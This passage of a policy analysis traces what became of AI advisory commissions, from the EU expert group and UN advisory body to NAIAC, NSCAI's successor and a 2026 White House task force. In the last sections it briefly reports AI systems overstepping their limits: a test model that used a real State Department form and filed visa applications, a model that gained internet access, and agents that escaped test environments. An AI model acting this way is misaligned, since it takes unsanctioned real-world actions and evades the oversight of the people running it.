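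The Commission published its proposal for the AI Act on 21 April 2021. It wrote that the minimum requirements for high-risk AI derived from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organizations had tried out. The Act became law in 2024.

High-risk systems include AI used in hiring, credit, education and policing, as well as AI that serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. The table shows what happened to each of the seven requirements.

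| Requirement in 2019 | Duties in the AI Act for high-risk systems | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | People must be able to monitor, override and stop the system (Article 14) | Yes |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) | Yes |
| Privacy and data governance | Standards for training and test data (Article 10); privacy mostly left to existing law | Yes |
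| Transparency | Automatic logs and clear instructions for users (Articles 12 and 13) | Yes |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data, accessibility, and rights assessments by some users (Articles 10, 16 and 27) | Partly |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Voluntary codes of conduct (Article 95) | Mostly no |
| Accountability | Documentation, quality management and a right to an explanation of some decisions (Articles 11, 17 and 86) | Yes |

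The guidelines had covered all AI, but these duties apply only to high-risk systems. For most other systems, the full list of seven appears only in recital 27, an introductory paragraph that helps courts interpret the law but creates no duties of its own. In 2023 the European Parliament had proposed an article requiring everyone covered by the Act to make their "best efforts" to follow six general principles taken from the guidelines, but negotiators turned the idea into the recital. A company that sells hiring software must therefore check its data for bias, while one that recommends films is only encouraged to adopt a voluntary code.

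The law kept the least of what the group wanted on societal and environmental well-being. A regulator can test whether a person is able to stop a machine, but deciding whether a product is good for society is much harder. Developers of general-purpose models must document energy use, which is a small part of what the group had in mind.

The Commission's acknowledgement makes it fairly clear that the group influenced the Act's content, but it had less influence on the Act's structure. The system of risk classes, checks before sale and market inspectors comes largely from EU product safety law, and EU data protection law already gave people some right to human review of automated decisions. The group supplied a list of qualities that lawyers could fit into this existing system. Its second report, in June 2019, called for a ban on mass scoring of individuals, and the Act includes a ban on social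 scoring.

The bans took effect in February 2025, but most high-risk duties were not due to apply until August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. In May 2026 negotiators for the Parliament and the member states agreed to delay the duties until December 2027 for uses such as hiring and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The earlier of those dates is more than eight years after the expert group published its requirements. The agreement also added a ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent.

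### From the UN advisory body to a scientific panel

Guterres's 39-member High-Level Advisory Body on AI published its final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, on 19 September 2024. The body considered an international AI agency with powers to monitor and enforce rules but did not recommend one at that stage. Its seven proposals were more modest.

| Proposal | What followed |
|---|---|
| An international scientific panel on AI | The General Assembly created one in August 2025 |
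| A policy dialogue between governments twice a year | A dialogue once a year |
| An exchange for AI standards | Left mainly to existing standards organizations |
| A network to train people and share expertise | Left mainly to voluntary cooperation |
| A global fund for AI | No fund in the 2025 resolution |
| A global framework for AI data | A UN working group on data governance in general |
| An AI office in the UN Secretariat | A wider office for digital and emerging technologies |

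Three days after the report, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, which committed them to setting up a scientific panel and a dialogue on AI. Diplomats had negotiated the text for months, so the final report can't have persuaded them, though the advisory body's interim report of December 2023 may have helped. Canada and France had already proposed an international panel on AI in 2018, modelled on the UN's climate science panel.

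The General Assembly set out the details in a resolution adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025. The scientific panel has 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. It must publish a yearly summary of research that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it may describe a danger but not tell governments what to do about it. It does not cover military AI. The resolution scheduled the first two dialogues for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027, and made the panel's findings one of the main inputs.

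In February 2026 the General Assembly approved Guterres's list of panel members by 117 votes to 2. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, voted against it, as did Paraguay. The panel can still review published research without American help, but it has no power to demand a company's unpublished test results.

The advisory body's work led mainly to a second advisory body and a yearly meeting, which cost governments little and oblige them to do almost nothing. The global fund would have required substantial funding, and in February 2026 Guterres was still appealing for $3 billion to start one.

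### Sponsors who already wanted to act

None of the three panels was created in response to a crisis, and all had an executive sponsor. Only California's had a narrow mandate. The table shows how far the sponsor or the relevant lawmakers had committed to act, and whether the result came within Tama's two-year limit.

| Panel | Commitment to act | Result within two years |
|---|---|---|
| California's working group | Newsom promised to seek legislation when he vetoed SB 1047 | A binding law |
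| EU expert group | Von der Leyen promised a law three months after the guidelines | No law |
| UN advisory body | Member states promised a panel and a dialogue three days after the final report | A panel and a dialogue |

California's group did best, as Tama's conditions would predict. The EU guidelines would fail Tama's two-year test, because the Commission published its proposal thirteen days after the two years ended and the law took three more years. This result reflects the speed of EU legislation more than the guidelines themselves, which had a larger effect on binding rules than most commission reports do.

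None of these cases involved a crisis, so the sponsor's commitment explains the results better. This explanation also fits the Nordic commissions and American failures such as the USCC's AGI project and NSCAI's digital academy, which had no committed sponsor. But three successes without a crisis cannot show how much more the panels would have achieved during a crisis.

A panel's influence is also harder to see when its sponsor is already committed to passing a law. If Newsom was going to sign some AI safety law anyway, the working group affected only its contents and timing. The three considerations for reviewing the threshold are good evidence of such an effect, but they are a small part of the law. The EU expert group probably changed more than the Californian group did, because its seven requirements shaped the main duties on high-risk AI, although its sponsor had not promised a law when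 the group reported.

Even a committed sponsor adopted mainly measures that placed little burden on developers. SB 53's supporters argued in the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". Anthropic, one of the developers the law covers, supported it. Outside audits would have gone further, but they were dropped during negotiations.

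### Where race arguments appeared

The three panels put little emphasis on AI as a race. The EU group said trustworthy AI could help European companies compete, but it did not base its requirements on defeating a rival. The UN body was advising nearly every country, so it was not in a position to urge one of them to beat the others.

After some people who commented on California's March draft raised US competitiveness and geopolitics, Bommasani and colleagues added a discussion of both to the final version. They argued that high standards had helped American technology succeed abroad, and that a serious safety failure could damage its reputation while countries were choosing whose AI to adopt. Competitiveness is a common argument against regulation, but they used it to argue for regulation. The point about reputation is plausible for a hospital or a bank choosing an AI supplier, but less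 so for a customer who cares mostly about price.

Opponents of the rules relied more on arguments about competition. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, warned California's legislators that uncertainty under SB 53 could push AI development "out of state or abroad". In his December 2025 order against state AI laws, Trump said the United States was in a race with adversaries for supremacy. The European Commission presented its delay of the AI Act as part of a plan to make European companies more competitive, a year after former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi warned in a report that Europe was falling behind the United States and China.

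The United States objected to the UN's work mainly on grounds of sovereignty. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. The UN's new scientific panel has no such control. Its mandate also excludes military AI, the field in which governments are most likely to see themselves as racing each other.

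## What happens when a commission ends or loses its sponsor

A panel's sponsor may lose an election or stop taking an interest in its work. The US National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) advised President Joe Biden for less than three years, then had to offer its advice to President Donald Trump, who had revoked Biden's main executive order on AI on his first day back in office. The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) closed on schedule in October 2021, but its chairman, Eric Schmidt, funded a new organization where some of the commission's staff could continue the work.

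### The National AI Advisory Committee

Congress required the committee in section 5104 of the National AI Initiative Act, part of the fiscal 2021 defence policy act. The Commerce Department set it up later in 2021, as ITPro's *Commerce Department creates an artificial intelligence committee* reported. Its members included executives from Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia, a co-founder of Anthropic, a trade union official and several professors.

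In its first annual report, NAIAC (2023) set out 14 objectives and 24 actions. It wanted companies and agencies to use the AI risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It also asked for a chief responsible AI officer, an emerging technology council, a national research computing resource, AI training for civil servants, and enough money to enforce civil rights law against AI systems that discriminate.

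Biden's AI order followed in October 2023. NAIAC (2024) listed eight areas in which the order had put the committee's advice into practice, including chief AI officers in federal agencies and a White House AI council. The order did match the advice, but several of the ideas had other backers. NSCAI had already proposed the research resource and easier immigration for AI experts, and NIST had written its framework on Congress's orders. The committee more plausibly influenced the new posts and councils, though the order did not follow its designs exactly.

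NAIAC took a broad view of AI safety. Its *Statement* (2023) warned that arguments about existential risk should not distract from AI's existing harms or crowd out discussion of its benefits. The following May, its *Findings & Recommendations* (2024) called the evidence for catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative", but still asked for substantial funding to study and measure AI's dangers. The committee advised the new US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST, to examine bias and organizational failures as well as the most advanced models. It cited a finding that 86 per cent of evaluations of generative AI measured what a system could do, not how people used it or how it affected society.

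### A draft for a new president

In late January 2025, NAIAC approved a draft report for Trump with ten priorities, from AI in schools to law enforcement. The members clearly wrote it with him in mind, putting competitiveness first among its themes and citing orders from his first term in support of their proposals. The draft also wrongly credited Trump with signing NAIAC's founding law in December 2019. Congress passed that law over his veto, and it took effect in January 2021.

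The members kept much of their earlier programme but presented it differently. They asked for more money for the AI Safety Institute, contrasting its budget of about $10 million with the roughly $290 billion of venture capital invested in AI over five years. They argued that investors and customers would not trust AI without agreed safety tests. They also wanted a national AI literacy campaign, help for workers who lose their jobs to AI, and a White House task force on AI-driven scams and blackmail.

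The committee's chair, Miriam Vogel, hoped the draft would start a dialogue with the new administration, according to FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump*. By the time of the vote, links on the committee's web page, including the one to members' biographies, redirected to the White House site.

Trump did adopt policies on some of the same subjects. In April 2025 he signed an order on AI education that created a task force and a national student competition. The competition somewhat resembles the committee's proposal for education "hackathons", but AI education had many supporters, and no public record connects the order to the draft.

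The advice on the AI Safety Institute fared worse. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In March, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as the spread of AI through the US economy, the use of American AI abroad, competition with China, secure deployment, and protection from adversaries. Security testing fits that list, but the committee's concerns about bias and social harm do not. NIST also dropped "safety" from the name of a related consortium of outside organizations (FedScoop, *A federal AI consortium reemerges with a new name*).

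### A committee that exists without meeting

Nobody has formally abolished the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC). In July 2026, its page on the NIST website listed no scheduled meetings and included instructions to email for the names of current members. Members serve three-year terms, according to the Department of Commerce, so the first appointments ran out in spring 2025 unless the secretary renewed them.

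NIST has kept asking for nominations. The law firm Akin (2025) reported one call, which had a revised agenda, in its August and September newsletter. NIST told applicants that they might have to advise on topics from Trump's AI Action Plan, including infrastructure and "international AI diplomacy and security".

The committee's legal basis probably explains why it remains in law but is not fully active. Congress required it and set no end date, so the administration can't lawfully abolish it without a new law. But the law leaves appointments to the secretary of commerce, and the president doesn't have to read the advice. Trump was willing to appoint other outside advisers. In March 2026 he named the first members of his own science and technology council, according to the White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors on Science* (2026).

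The committee's past work is still available, though not conveniently. NIST's *NAIAC* (2025) lists 19 archived sets of recommendations, including proposals for reporting AI incidents and for public rules on high-risk AI in policing. The links lead to copies at the Internet Archive, a non-profit library, instead of a government site.

### Three other endings

The Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board had more famous members but a weaker legal position. Biden's AI order had called for it, and in April 2024 the Department of Homeland Security appointed 22 members, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Nvidia and Microsoft. That November the department published a framework it had developed with the board for using AI safely in power grids, water systems and other critical infrastructure. The framework set out voluntary responsibilities for cloud companies, AI developers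 and infrastructure operators.

On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary of the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees. TechTarget's *Cyber Safety Review Board axed in DHS cost-cutting move* quotes the stated reason, a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources". A senator replied in a letter published by the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) that every president has a right to choose advisers, but that removing them all without replacements was "brash and shortsighted".

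The Department of Homeland Security then abolished the AI board itself, along with seven other bodies, from 7 March. In its *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025), the department cited an order from Trump to find unnecessary committees and said the closures were in its best interest. The committees were discretionary, meaning that no law required the department to keep them.

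Britain's government let its AI Council close in mid-2023, though the governing party had not changed. Ministers had appointed the council's members in 2019 to advise on research, skills, data and the use of AI across the economy. Its *AI Roadmap* of January 2021 made 16 recommendations, including a national AI strategy, which the government published that September. When the council closed, the government said that members' terms had ended and that it would consult a wider group of experts. By then, ministers had turned to the risks of advanced AI and were setting up a taskforce that became the AI Safety Institute.

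The Industrial Advisory Committee is a useful comparison because it worked on competitiveness. The 2021 act that required NAIAC also required this committee, to advise on federal chip research. It met five times between December 2022 and August 2024. One of its working groups' recommendations was that the Commerce Department use existing federal programmes to train chip workers.

The charter of the Commerce Department committee that advised on semiconductor research was due for renewal in November 2025, but the department neither renewed it nor appointed new members. *Semiconductors* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office, found that Commerce had no plan or timetable for bringing the committee back. By then the department had also cancelled $7.8 billion of awards in the research programmes the committee was supposed to guide. Officials said the changes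 were meant to match the administration's priorities. Commerce accepted the auditors' criticism and promised a new committee.

| Body | End | Stated reason | What became of its advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| US National AI Advisory Committee | Never abolished; no meetings scheduled in July 2026 | None | Biden's order adopted parts, and Trump revoked the order; some measures survive |
| Homeland Security AI board | 7 March 2025 | In the department's best interest, after an order against unnecessary committees | A voluntary framework, with no board to promote or update it |
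| UK AI Council | Mid-2023 | Terms had ended; a wider group of experts would advise | A national AI strategy in 2021 |
| Industrial Advisory Committee | Lapsed November 2025 | None specific to the committee | Commerce cancelled most of the awards under the programmes it advised on |

Officials also stopped listening to advisers on subjects other than safety. The chip committee served a goal that Biden and Trump shared, and Congress had required it by law, but it still lapsed when officials changed related programmes. The British council's main proposal did better because ministers adopted it while they were still listening to the council.

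### The Special Competitive Studies Project

Schmidt announced the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a non-profit, in October 2021, within days of NSCAI's closure. The Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation provided its initial funding. Schmidt became SCSP's chair, and NSCAI's executive director, Ylli Bajraktari, became its chief executive. NSCAI's vice chair, Bob Work, joined SCSP's board of advisers. Several other commission staff also moved to SCSP, including Rama Elluru and PJ Maykish.

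NSCAI spent its final months promoting its report, and the new organization gave the same people more time to do that and to work on new subjects. Its first major report, *Mid-Decade Challenges to National Competitiveness* (2022), argued that the years from 2025 to 2030 could decide the technological competition with China. Further reports covered defence, intelligence, the economy and generative AI. The organization also started a large annual exhibition in Washington, where AI companies could meet officials and military officers.

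The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) took up some of the unadopted recommendations of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI), including a White House technology council, which Biden never created. SCSP also proposed a new agency for open-source intelligence, the analysis of publicly available information, but Congress did not create it.

SCSP has come closer to success on nuclear fusion. In 2025, a commission it convened, with Senators Maria Cantwell and Jim Risch as co-chairs, called for a $10 billion federal investment. The Energy Department set up a separate fusion office that November, but without money on that scale. Fusion companies had already been asking for more support, so SCSP deserves at most part of the credit.

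The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) does not seem to have published a yearly scorecard of its recommendations. Its effect is more likely to come from regular contact with officials, which is hard to measure. Jake Sullivan, for example, spoke at its 2022 conference.

### Where the commissioners and staff went

NSCAI's members and staff spread well beyond the organization that Schmidt funded.

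| Person | Role at NSCAI | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Jason Matheny | Commissioner | White House technology and national security official, 2021; president of RAND, 2022 |
| Eric Horvitz | Commissioner | Member of Biden's science and technology council, 2021 |
| Gilman Louie | Commissioner | Head of America's Frontier Fund, a non-profit investor in strategic technology; member of the President's Intelligence Advisory Board, 2022 |
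| Andrew Moore | Commissioner | AI adviser to US Central Command, 2023 |
| Eric Schmidt | Chair | Member of Congress's commission on biotechnology and national security, 2022 |
| Ylli Bajraktari | Executive director | Chief executive of SCSP, 2021; member of NAIAC, 2022 |
| Seth Center | Senior adviser | SCSP, then deputy envoy for emerging technology at the State Department, 2023 |

Most of them were prominent before they joined, so they didn't owe their careers to the commission. But their new posts let them promote its ideas in ways a printed report couldn't. Bajraktari's place on NAIAC is a small example. In its first report, that committee asked Congress and the White House to fund the office of the State Department's new technology envoy, where Center was already working. This overlap in people makes it hard to tell which body an idea came from.

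Matheny is the most important case, and the hardest to explain as part of one continuing programme. Before NSCAI, he founded CSET, the Georgetown research centre, with money from Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also funds much research on AI's catastrophic risks. After working in the White House, he took over RAND, a large policy research institute. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND researchers had helped draft Biden's AI order, including a requirement that developers tell the government about their most powerful models and safety test results. It also reported that RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. RAND denied that its donors determined its advice.

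The reporting requirement was not one of NSCAI's main proposals. Matheny kept his expertise and contacts after the commission ended, but at RAND he used them for a different agenda, one closer to his earlier work on existential risk.

### How the Solarium commission continued

The Cyberspace Solarium Commission's legal mandate ended in December 2021, two months after NSCAI closed. Its members also agreed to continue its work privately through CSC 2.0, a non-profit project at the donor-funded Foundation for Defense of Democracies.

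The project kept two advantages that SCSP lacked. First, its co-chairs, Senator Angus King and Representative Mike Gallagher, were still in Congress. Commission members in Congress sent the appropriations committees lists of programmes to fund, with 42 programmes for fiscal 2022. Ma and Montgomery reported that Congress had funded or otherwise addressed 29 of the priorities on these lists by September 2022. Second, Congress had told the original commission to review progress every year, so the private project was continuing a task that began as a public one.

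CSC 2.0 has mostly followed up on the original recommendations, though it also does new research. Its yearly grades let outsiders track what happens to each recommendation, which they can't do for SCSP's recommendations.

Chris Inglis, a member of the Solarium commission, became the first national cyber director in 2021, a post that Congress had created on the commission's recommendation. None of NSCAI's commissioners got as direct a chance to carry out their own advice.

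### Normal advocacy or private influence

SCSP can be defended as an ordinary part of how commissions work. Jordan Tama found that a commission's influence depends partly on what its members do after they report. Once the public money stops, they need other funding to campaign for their recommendations. Some of the most respected commissions have done this kind of follow-up. Members of the 9/11 Commission, for example, raised private money for a project that campaigned for their recommendations and graded the government's progress until the end of 2005.

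The opposing argument is that private money can extend one view of a problem long after the public mandate has ended. Congress gave NSCAI about three years to study AI and national security. Schmidt could then fund work with the same outlook for as long as he liked, while a commissioner who had drawn a different lesson from the same evidence had no equivalent fund. Schmidt also had investments in AI companies, so the conflict-of-interest charges made during the commission's lifetime still applied after it closed.

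Private status also removed the main safeguards. A court had forced NSCAI to open its meetings and release its papers, but the laws the court applied do not cover a private non-profit like SCSP. SCSP doesn't have to balance its board or let the public watch its advisers debate.

The 9/11 project is an imperfect precedent for SCSP. It lasted little more than a year and concentrated on a fixed list of recommendations, while SCSP chooses new subjects and has no obvious end date. SCSP is therefore an ordinary think tank, which is legitimate, but officials should not treat its reports as if they still had the authority of a congressionally appointed commission.

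SCSP's overall purpose is still American competitiveness, but SCSP and its founder, Schmidt, have done more than repeat the commission's report. In 2023 SCSP worked with Johns Hopkins University's Applied Physics Laboratory on a method for regulators to identify the uses of AI with the greatest potential for harm or benefit. Two years later Schmidt co-wrote the paper against a Manhattan Project for superintelligence.

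### Successors to safety-minded panels

No panel with a strong interest in safety or ethics seems to have produced a private successor on the scale of SCSP, but some had public successors. The European Commission turned its expert group's requirements into a bill, and the UN replaced its advisory body with a scientific panel. Britain's AI Safety Institute had far more money and technical staff than the AI Council ever had, though it grew out of the government's taskforce rather than the council's advice.

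A government body that takes over the work of a private campaign can have more power than the campaign did, but it depends on the government's continued interest. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the United States dropped "safety" from its own institute's name four months later.

Lack of money for AI safety can't be the whole explanation. Open Philanthropy made large grants to CSET and RAND, and donors have also paid for fellowships that place AI specialists in congressional offices. But this money mostly supports researchers and their own proposals. It does not pay anyone to spend years pressing for recommendations such as NAIAC's 24 actions.

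NSCAI was unusual because it had a billionaire chair and a professional staff that could move together to a new organization. NAIAC's members had full-time jobs elsewhere, and NIST employees handled its administration, so a donor who wanted to keep NAIAC going in 2025 would have had to build an organization almost from nothing.

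## How a crisis changes what a commission can achieve

A commission's report can also gain influence after the commission closes, even with no successor to promote it, if an event makes politicians want what it proposed. The best-known example is the report of the US Commission on National Security/21st Century, usually called the Hart-Rudman Commission after its co-chairs, former senators Gary Hart, a Democrat, and Warren Rudman, a Republican.

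### The homeland security plan that waited

The Defense Department set up the Hart-Rudman Commission in 1998, without a disaster to prompt it. In January 2001 the commissioners warned that a direct attack on Americans at home was likely within 25 years. Their main proposal was a homeland security agency that would combine the federal disaster agency with the Coast Guard, the customs service and the border patrol. Tama recounts that the press barely covered the report and George W. Bush's new administration largely ignored it. Representative Mac Thornberry introduced a bill to create the agency that March, but the House had not voted on it by September.

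After the attacks of 11 September, journalists rediscovered the report. Senator Joseph Lieberman, who chaired the Governmental Affairs Committee, called Hart and Rudman to testify and then introduced a bill based on their plan. In November 2002 Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, which brought together about 22 organizations and 180,000 employees.

Bush's first choice after the attacks suggests that they alone could have led to something much smaller than a new department. In December 2000 another panel, led by the Virginia governor James Gilmore, had proposed a White House office to coordinate work against terrorism. Bush at first preferred a similar arrangement, and he opposed a department until June 2002. A congressional aide told Tama that without the Hart-Rudman Commission "the department wouldn't exist", though one aide's view isn't proof.

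Politicians took up the part of the report that seemed to address the attacks, and the attacks did much less to advance the rest. The commissioners had called the neglect of science and education the greatest danger to the country after a weapon of mass destruction in an American city. They wanted federal research spending to double by 2010, but it did not.

Congress created the department 22 months after the report, just inside Tama's two-year limit. If the attacks had come two years later, the same proposal would have counted as a failure.

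### A panel created by the attack

Congress created the 9/11 Commission more than fourteen months after the attacks, and two days after Bush signed the law establishing the Department of Homeland Security. The commissioners found that intelligence agencies had missed the plot because they did not share information. In July 2004 they proposed a director of national intelligence and a national counterterrorism centre. Bush and the leaders of the congressional intelligence committees opposed the changes at first, but strong public support overcame their resistance, according to Tama. Congress passed the main proposals that December.

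The commission's design helped its members agree. A survey of six congressional commissions, which Andy Wright introduced for the legal site Just Security, sets out the rules. No more than five of the ten members could belong to one party, and none could work for the government, so serving legislators could not join. The commission could also subpoena witnesses and documents. It issued only three subpoenas, but its co-chairs later described the threat of subpoenas as crucial.

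Slade Gorton, a Republican member of the 9/11 Commission, recalled that he and others chose not to write minority opinions because a divided report would have had less effect. When Attorney General John Ashcroft blamed Jamie Gorelick, a Democratic member, for failed counterterrorism policies, the Republican members were especially quick to defend her.

The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created in 2009, also followed a disaster and had subpoena power. But Democratic leaders chose six of its ten members and Republican leaders chose four, and the members split six to four over the final report. The report hardly mattered for legislation. Congress had not asked the commission for recommendations, and it had passed its main financial reform, the Dodd-Frank Act, six months before the report came out. That law started from a template that the Treasury secretary had drawn up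 in 2009.

A crisis can help a commission by reviving an existing proposal, which saves time, though the proposal may only partly fit what happened. It can also lead to a new panel, which can investigate what went wrong while the public is paying attention, but others may write the law before it reports. The 9/11 Commission avoided that problem because Congress had reorganized homeland security first and had left the intelligence agencies mostly unchanged.

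### Whether 2026 counts as a crisis for AI

Before 2026, the AI commissions had neither kind of help, since no AI disaster had prompted them or followed their reports. Pressure on politicians then grew quickly. In September 2026, the heads of the leading AI companies were calling for a slowdown and regulation. On the 23rd, technology executives urged the United Nations to act, as Barrett reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026).

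OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026).

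These events probably fall short of Tama's definition of a crisis, which requires a disaster or a government scandal. OpenAI's model did no reported damage, and the failure was a company's rather than a government's. The cyberattacks come closer, but the British agency thought ordinary good security would have prevented nearly all of them. They were also many separate incidents, without the single date and cause that people could point to after 11 September.

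But Tama's definition of a crisis is a proxy for political pressure, and that pressure was strong by late 2026. A Quinnipiac poll found that 91 per cent of Americans wanted safety guardrails for AI and 74 per cent distrusted the leaders of AI companies, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026). Senator Bernie Sanders declared a national emergency over AI, though a senator's declaration has no legal force.

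Concern about a problem may not be enough for a commission to succeed. In 2010 many politicians worried about the federal debt, but the next year Congress had still not adopted the debt commission's proposals. Tama thought this was partly because there was no sense of crisis, though he considered it too early to call the commission a failure. In 1982, by contrast, the Social Security pension system was about to run short of money, and everyone could see when. A commission led by Alan Greenspan gave both parties political cover for a compromise. AI in 2026 was somewhere between the two cases, because the warnings were more urgent than those about the debt but nobody could say when the danger would arrive.

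### The Super Intelligence Force

President Donald Trump responded on 4 October by announcing a task force of officials, the Super Intelligence Force, named after the term he now prefers to "artificial intelligence". Its chair is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, a post that exists because the 9/11 Commission proposed it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent are also members.

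The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It has no budget or legal authority of its own, as Stan noted in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), but members can use the powers of the agencies they run.

The task force adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October and has 120 days from then to report, according to Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026). Its report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. It must cover AI's risks and opportunities and determine the federal government's responsibilities, according to the Wall Street Journal article quoted in Political Wire's *New AI Czar Unveils Goals* (2026). Clayton said the group would prevent overregulation that stifles innovation, according to Deccan Chronicle's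 *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

The force first acted in response to an accident during a test at Anthropic. A model was supposed to complete a practice copy of a government form, but when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and used it. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) recounts that it filed 20 incomplete visa applications in May and August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic itself reported the episode. The force then told AI companies to disclose incidents immediately, which *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes as its first "action".

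At the October meeting, members put Michael in charge of designing a process for such reports. They also agreed to ask the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology to study three kinds of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". They did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

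In early December the force agreed on deadlines with SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, the six companies that had signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September. Each company promised to form an internal safety-monitoring team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January they must have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. But Stan points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

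The force achieved a lot in two months. California's legislators considered requiring outside audits in 2025 but dropped the idea, while within weeks of its first meeting the force got six companies to promise them. That promise is not legally binding, however, and Microsoft and Amazon attended the signing of the accord but declined to join.

### Why a task force of officials isn't independent

A commission's proposals are credible partly because its members don't work for the politicians who receive them. Every leader of the Super Intelligence Force works for Trump, and he has told them much of what to conclude. Curi's *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (2026) reports that Kupor described the president's orders as a safe path forward that does not hold up innovation or cost America its lead, and said, "We need to win." A member who decided that the country should slow down would have to contradict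 those orders.

The officials disagree about oversight. Curi reported that Bessent and Wiles had encouraged some oversight, including voluntary government reviews of new models, while Michael was wary of rules that could slow development. Their final report may show which side won, but a Democrat in Congress would have little reason to treat it as a bipartisan compromise.

Officials are also poorly placed to investigate their own government. The White House at first resisted giving the 9/11 Commission access to the president's daily intelligence briefings, and the commissioners negotiated until some of them could read the documents. A task force that answers to the chief of staff would be unlikely to press as hard or publish what it found.

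The same problem may affect the experts the force relies on. In November 2026 staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre were reporting informally to a White House office, an arrangement that raised concerns about their independence, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The science council's study of risk will be closer to a commission's work because the council has members from outside government, but Trump appoints them.

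Ferguson has another conflict because he opened a Federal Trade Commission investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI testing group METR over AI agents that escaped their test environments. Companies may hesitate to tell the force everything about an accident when one of the force's leaders could use the information in an investigation. Companies can find it easier to be candid with advisory commissions, which have no power to punish them.

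### Zoë Baird's proposal for a commission

On 23 October 2026 Zoë Baird, a former adviser to Biden's commerce secretary, proposed that Congress create a bipartisan commission. *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue* (Baird, 2026) calls for an initial report within six months, so that the new Congress could start on legislation in spring 2027. Members would include the leaders of relevant congressional committees, former officials, public interest groups, companies and independent experts.

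Baird gave the commission four questions:

- What should the federal government do about AI, and what capabilities does it need?
- What should developers and users of AI be responsible for, and how should the government enforce those duties?
- How should companies, agencies and allied governments share information about risks?
- Which international agreements are most urgent, including with China?

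No member of Congress appears to have introduced a bill to create Baird's commission by early December. An earlier bill, the National AI Commission Act, would have created a 20-member panel split evenly between the parties. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Ken Buck, a Republican, introduced it in June 2023, but it never reached a vote. In February 2024 House leaders instead formed a task force of sitting members, with Lieu as a co-chair.

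The table compares Baird's design with the two earlier crisis commissions and the Super Intelligence Force.

| | 9/11 Commission | Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission | Super Intelligence Force | Baird's commission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creator | Congress | Congress | President Trump | Congress |
| Members | Ten outsiders, five from each party | Ten outsiders, six chosen by Democrats and four by Republicans | Senior officials | Legislators and outsiders, with no stated party split |
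| Subpoena power | Yes | Yes | None of its own | Not specified |
| Time to report | About 20 months | About 20 months | 120 days | Six months for a first report |
| Agreement | Unanimous | Party-line split | Not yet known | Not yet known |

The timetable is the weakest part of the plan, because Congress is slow to set up panels. The National Security Commission on AI (NSCAI) published a short initial report almost a year after its founding law. At that speed, Baird's commission would not have reported until autumn 2027, even if Congress had created it on the day her article appeared. California's working group published a draft in under six months, but it had only three leaders, and the governor could appoint them without a vote.

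Baird's own precedents also suggest a smaller task. One is the Aspin-Brown Commission, which reconsidered the role of US intelligence after the Cold War. It reported more than six years after the Berlin Wall fell, and the people Tama interviewed rated its impact slightly below the typical commission's.

The other is a private task force that the Markle Foundation convened in April 2002, when Baird led the foundation. Baird writes that it produced a plan for sharing intelligence within six months, that agencies began to use the plan, and that the 9/11 Commission later absorbed it. This is a participant's account, but if it is right, the group was fast because it dealt with a single problem. Tama found that narrow mandates work better, and Baird's third question is about as narrow as the task force's, while the other three cover most of AI policy. A private group could also start before Congress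 agreed on anything.

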